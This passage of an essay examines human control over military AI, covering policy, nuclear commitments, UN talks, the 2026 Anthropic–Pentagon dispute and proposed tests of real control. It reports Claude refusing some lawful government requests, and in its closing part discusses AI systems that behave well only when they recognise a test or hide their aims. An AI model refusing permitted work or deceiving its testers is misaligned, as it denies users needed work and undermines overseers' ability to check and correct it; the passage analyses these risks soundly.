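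The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding test of human control in 2018. They argued that a system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and that at least one of those people must understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. A sea mine that sinks any large ship fails the first condition because it would sink a hospital ship as well as a destroyer. A system that outthinks everyone who deploys it may fail the second.

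American policy uses a looser phrase. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development starts and again before troops get them. Some weapons that defend ships or bases under an operator's supervision don't need this approval, and the deputy secretary can waive it in an emergency.

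The word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon vary how much human judgment it requires, which is useful because missile defence needs faster decisions than an assault on a town. But the directive sets no minimum. If officials decide that careful testing and a commander's decision to switch the weapon on are enough, nobody has to judge any particular target.

Governments have made stronger promises of human control over nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 said that a person would stay in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some such commitment, all except Israel and North Korea.

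The Lima statement is worth having because it rules out the most frightening arrangement without requiring either side to give up anything it seems to want. But it includes no means of checking compliance, and it covers the decision without mentioning the analysis behind it. If software indicates that 200 missiles are on their way and that a president has eight minutes to respond, he still makes the decision, but it rests mostly on the software's analysis. The American review comes closer to addressing this problem with the word "informing".

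The United Nations has made slower progress. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding agreement by 2026. An expert group had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to work out what an agreement might contain. Its draft would ban weapons that people can't use with suitable judgment and control, and regulate the rest. The group works by consensus, so any one country can block it. In November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution on these weapons in a General Assembly committee, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind those two countries, which are among the most important military powers.

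### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over two contract clauses became the main legal test of who sets the limits on military AI. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its model Claude and built a version, Claude Gov, for national security work, but it refused to allow uses for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses".

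According to PJ Media's commentary on the case, *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic argued that today's leading models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon worried that Claude might fail to do a lawful job when an officer needed it. Claude had already refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. A disagreement over a sensitive overseas operation added to the Pentagon's concern.

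In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk, a label that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down, and the company challenged the decision in two courts under two laws.

In August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco. The law in her case mainly concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert government systems, and she found that the government hadn't justified treating Anthropic as one. She also found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism.

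ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The law in that case covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the working of the technology. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would manipulate Claude's design to keep it from doing necessary work. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motives. It also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against protected speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

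After the ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. The ruling did not stop other federal agencies from buying from Anthropic. Lin's decision stayed in force, and the company was considering a further appeal.

Both sides had a reasonable point about control. An elected government shouldn't have to ask a private company which lawful operations it may carry out, and a model that refuses in the middle of a battle could get soldiers killed. But if Anthropic is right about reliability, removing its restrictions would make the model refuse less often without giving commanders more control over what it does. The Pentagon could have tested that claim itself, which the court didn't need to do to decide a case about suppliers. Congress could settle who has authority by writing limits into law, which would bind every supplier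 and every defence secretary equally.

### How to tell whether control is real

A promise of human control means little unless outsiders can tell when that control is missing. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement that includes such a test. He told a parliamentary committee around the end of November 2026 that people must be able to tell when AI "is going wrong and step in", according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. To do that, people need to understand the system, have time to act and have the power to refuse, and an army could test for all three.

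An army could test whether its officers understand a machine's plans by planting serious mistakes in some of them. Suppose officers review 200 plans, 20 of which contain a planted mistake. If they reject 18 of those 20 and only nine of the 180 sound plans, they understand what they are reading. If they reject one of the 20 and nine of the 180, they are rejecting 5% of each group, which is no better than choosing at random. The army could repeat the test every year, and the results would probably get worse as the plans got cleverer.

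It could then choose to use only plans that its staff can follow, but these may be less likely to succeed. If the machine's best plan has an 80% chance of success and the best one that people can check has 70%, keeping control lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. A government might readily accept that in a small war but refuse to in a war it was losing. Using one AI to check another could reduce the loss, but people would have to be able to trust the checker, and Vaid's results give some reason to be careful about letting agents see one another's work.

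The time an officer has to decide is easier to measure. An inspector can compare how long she needs to judge a target with how long the system allows, and can check whether the system fires if she does nothing.

The power to refuse is the hardest to keep, because it depends on having an alternative to the system. If the twenty people who used Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps stopped trusting it, they couldn't do by hand the work that once took two thousand, and the rest would have moved to other jobs years earlier. An army that wants to be able to refuse has to keep some of those people, train them, and hold exercises with the system switched off. It also has to promote officers who refuse for good reasons, even when they turn out to be wrong.

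These tests work less well against a system that pursues other goals, since it might behave well whenever it recognised a test. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed sharply with a deadline, apparently without any intent to deceive its testers, and a system that did intend to deceive them would be harder to catch. An army can still limit what the system can do by keeping it away from weapons and from control of its own off-switch. Such limits make the system less useful, so commanders will face pressure to relax them as its record improves, even though a system hiding its aims would also produce a good record.
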